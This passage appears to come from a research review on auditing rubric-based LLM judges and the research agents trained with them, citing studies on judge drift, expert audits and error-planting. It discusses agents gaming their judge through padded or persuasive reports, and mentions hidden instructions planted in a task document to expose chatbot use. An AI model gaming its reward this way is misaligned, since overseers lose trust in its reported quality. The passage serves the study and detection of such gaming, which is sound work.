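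In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested how well a correction to a cheap judge's scores transfers from one model to another. The test used 4,961 chatbot prompts and five model configurations, with GPT-5 in place of human experts. They used one configuration's answers to learn how to convert the judge's scores into GPT-5's. The conversion held for three of the other configurations but overestimated quality by 0.31 for the fourth, which they had designed to be unhelpful. For scale, they give 0.72 as an example of a configuration's average quality. An agent that has learned to exploit its judge is likely to cause the same kind of failure, because its reports earn high scores for qualities that experts don't value.

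They recommend checking the correction on a small labelled sample from every new model. If the average remaining error isn't zero, the developer should estimate a new correction or make no claim about absolute quality. Skipping the correction was worse, since the 95% intervals from raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 runs. When GPT-5 labelled 5% of the answers, uncertainty about the correction accounted for about 90% of the total variance, so scoring more answers with the cheap judge would hardly have reduced it.

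A judge's behaviour can also change within a single training run. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes training an image model to show people wearing different clothes. The judge marked 14% of the criteria as failed early in training, 3% when the reward peaked and 19% by the end. Some of this variation may reflect real changes in the images, but the paper concludes that the judge gave different verdicts on images of similar quality.

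A judge accessed over the internet may also change, because its provider can update the model without notice. Li's solution is to have the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled texts. Since the texts and labels never change, only a change in the judge can affect the result. This method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. But it can't detect exploitation, because the fixed set contains none of the agent's new reports.

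### What developers have published

No developer appears to have published an expert audit repeated during the training of a research agent. Developers usually run a single human study of the finished model. The closest example is in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of language models. Its developers regularly examined records of the agents' work for reward hacking throughout training and used what they found to close loopholes in the training tasks. The share of records with confirmed hacking stayed below 2%. But those checks were for illegitimate shortcuts, so they may miss a report that gets a high score from the judge through padding.

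*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* reports the most informative expert study of a trained model. Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared research plans by the original and trained models for 100 research goals. Three experts rated each pair of plans, with 45 minutes each, for a total of 225 hours. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time (± 5.3 points) and scored its plans 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the original model's.

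The trained model won 77% of comparisons on meeting the requirements and 73% on soundness, but only 44% on clarity and 36% on feasibility. Its plans had become more thorough but also more complicated. An audit that recorded only overall preferences would not have shown the weaker results on clarity and feasibility.

The experts agreed that training had helped, but they agreed much less about which goals it had helped with. All three preferred the trained model's plan on 31 goals and the original's on 2. If each expert had chosen the trained model's plan at random 70% of the time, we would expect about 34 and 3. Ties may have lowered the actual counts, so the experts may have agreed somewhat more than this comparison suggests.

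The developers also had three language models judge the two systems' plans. The table shows how often each judge preferred the trained model in a separate automated comparison, and how well that judge agreed with the majority of experts on the audited goals.

| Rater | Preferred the trained model | Matched the experts' majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 70% | | |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 62% | 75% | 0.44 |
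| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 74% | 0.27 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 52% | 50% | 0.08 |

Claude 4 Sonnet's rubric scores guided the choice of checkpoint, but its preferences between plans matched the experts' no better than chance. Its rubric scores may still have been useful, because scoring a plan against a rubric is a different task from comparing two plans. The expert study can't confirm that the developers stopped training at the right time, because it compared the chosen checkpoint (step 100) only with the untrained model. Comparing it with a later checkpoint would have tested that decision directly.

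The judges disagreed even more in fields without an expert study. On medical goals, Claude preferred the trained model's plan only 29% of the time, while Gemini preferred it 69% of the time. These results don't show which judge was closer to what medical researchers would say. The developers ran the expert study only once, at the end, because of its cost. They add that anyone training a frontier model would also need experts for the checks during development, because no stronger model would be available to do them.

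The Step-DeepResearch developers had people compare complete research reports on 70 general tasks, in areas such as education, healthcare and social life. Evaluators didn't know which system had written each report. They picked a winner or called both good, fair or poor, scored four qualities separately and wrote down their reasons. The developers had also tried absolute scores, but evaluators' scores varied widely on a 0–10 scale, and a 0–3 scale was too coarse to show real differences.

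In one comparison, a version with an extra training stage before fine-tuning won 30 times and lost 21 times against the version without it. The developers take this as evidence that the stage brings reports closer to human preferences, but the 95% interval for its win rate among decided pairs runs from 45% to 72%, which includes an even split. The published comparisons are all between finished systems, so they don't show whether reports improved during reinforcement learning, when the training judge's reward was rising.

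Some audits check the labels used to train a judge rather than the agent trained with it. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate GPT-4o's marks. They manually checked 100 answers, covering 600 marks and 50 pairs. The human checkers agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of the marks, weighted by importance, and on 96% of the pairs. The disagreements were mostly about completeness, specificity and clarity.

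Those pairs were probably easier than the ones in training. Each question in the dataset has one answer written to earn full marks and one written to score poorly. The audited answers also came from a general dataset, while the reinforcement learning used science questions. Training with a small judge raised the model's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, but the audit didn't include the trained model's answers, so it can't show how much of this gain people would recognise.

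During informal testing described in Anthropic's 2025 account of its research system, people noticed that early agents consistently chose websites written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. The developers then added guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions, which helped. The account doesn't give the number of testers or the rate of errors, so we can't tell from it how much better people were than the automated judge, whose rubric also covered source quality.

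Open-ended reading lets people report faults that a rubric omits. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 conversations, its automated quality check flagged no failures, while human review confirmed 23 defects. Across all their reviews, half of the 30 recurring problems belonged to categories missing from the judge's rubric. The judge often described a problem in its notes, but the automated check didn't use those notes. Auditors of research reports should ask experts to explain their verdicts in writing, and check those explanations for faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

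### Can a persuasive report win over the experts too?

Experts can overrate confident prose, as automated judges can. If training exploits this shared bias, the experts will also prefer the later checkpoint, and the audit won't reveal the exploitation. How often this happens with research reports is unknown, but there is good evidence that experts miss errors and overrate plausible text.

The DeepFact specialists accepted at least 33 of 120 planted errors. The experts in the co-scientist study tended to mark a criterion as satisfied if the plan addressed it even imperfectly. The Step-DeepResearch evaluators only had to verify the key facts, because checking every claim in a long report by hand is slow and often unreliable. A false figure in a minor paragraph could easily pass all of these reviews.

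Experts may also have a language model do the work, in which case the audit compares one automated judge with another. In a pilot for the co-scientist study, the developers caught an annotator doing this. They made the rules stricter and added invisible instructions to the task document, so that a chatbot given the whole document would include a telltale phrase in its answer.

The most direct protection against persuasive prose is to have experts check sources. Hwang and colleagues had their experts pick five to eight central claims per report and compare them with the cited evidence. In an audit, it would be better to select some claims at random, because persuasive writing can draw readers to a report's strongest claims. Checking sources still won't catch a false claim that the cited source supports.

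More time and better evidence also help, as they did for the DeepFact specialists, as long as experts record their own verdict first. A second reviewer can catch mistaken criticisms. In one of Zhang and colleagues' reviews, a reviewer told to refute each finding confirmed only 85 of 147 suspected problems. This step can't catch errors the first reviewer missed.

An auditor can estimate how many errors experts overlook by planting known errors in copies of reports from both checkpoints and counting how many the experts find. These copies shouldn't count towards the comparison of the checkpoints, because the planted errors lower their quality. Suppose experts find 60% of the planted errors in the earlier checkpoint's reports but only 45% in the later one's. If they also find an average of 12 real errors in each earlier report and 9 in each later one, the later reports seem more accurate. But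 dividing by the detection rates gives an estimated 12 / 0.60 = 20 real errors per earlier report and 9 / 0.45 = 20 per later one, so the later reports have just as many errors, which are harder to find.

This correction assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. It also needs a large sample, since distinguishing detection rates of 60% and 45% takes about 173 planted errors per checkpoint. It fails if experts find nothing, because no correction can turn a count of zero into an estimate of how many defects there were. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their ordering agent, whose automated check reported no defects.
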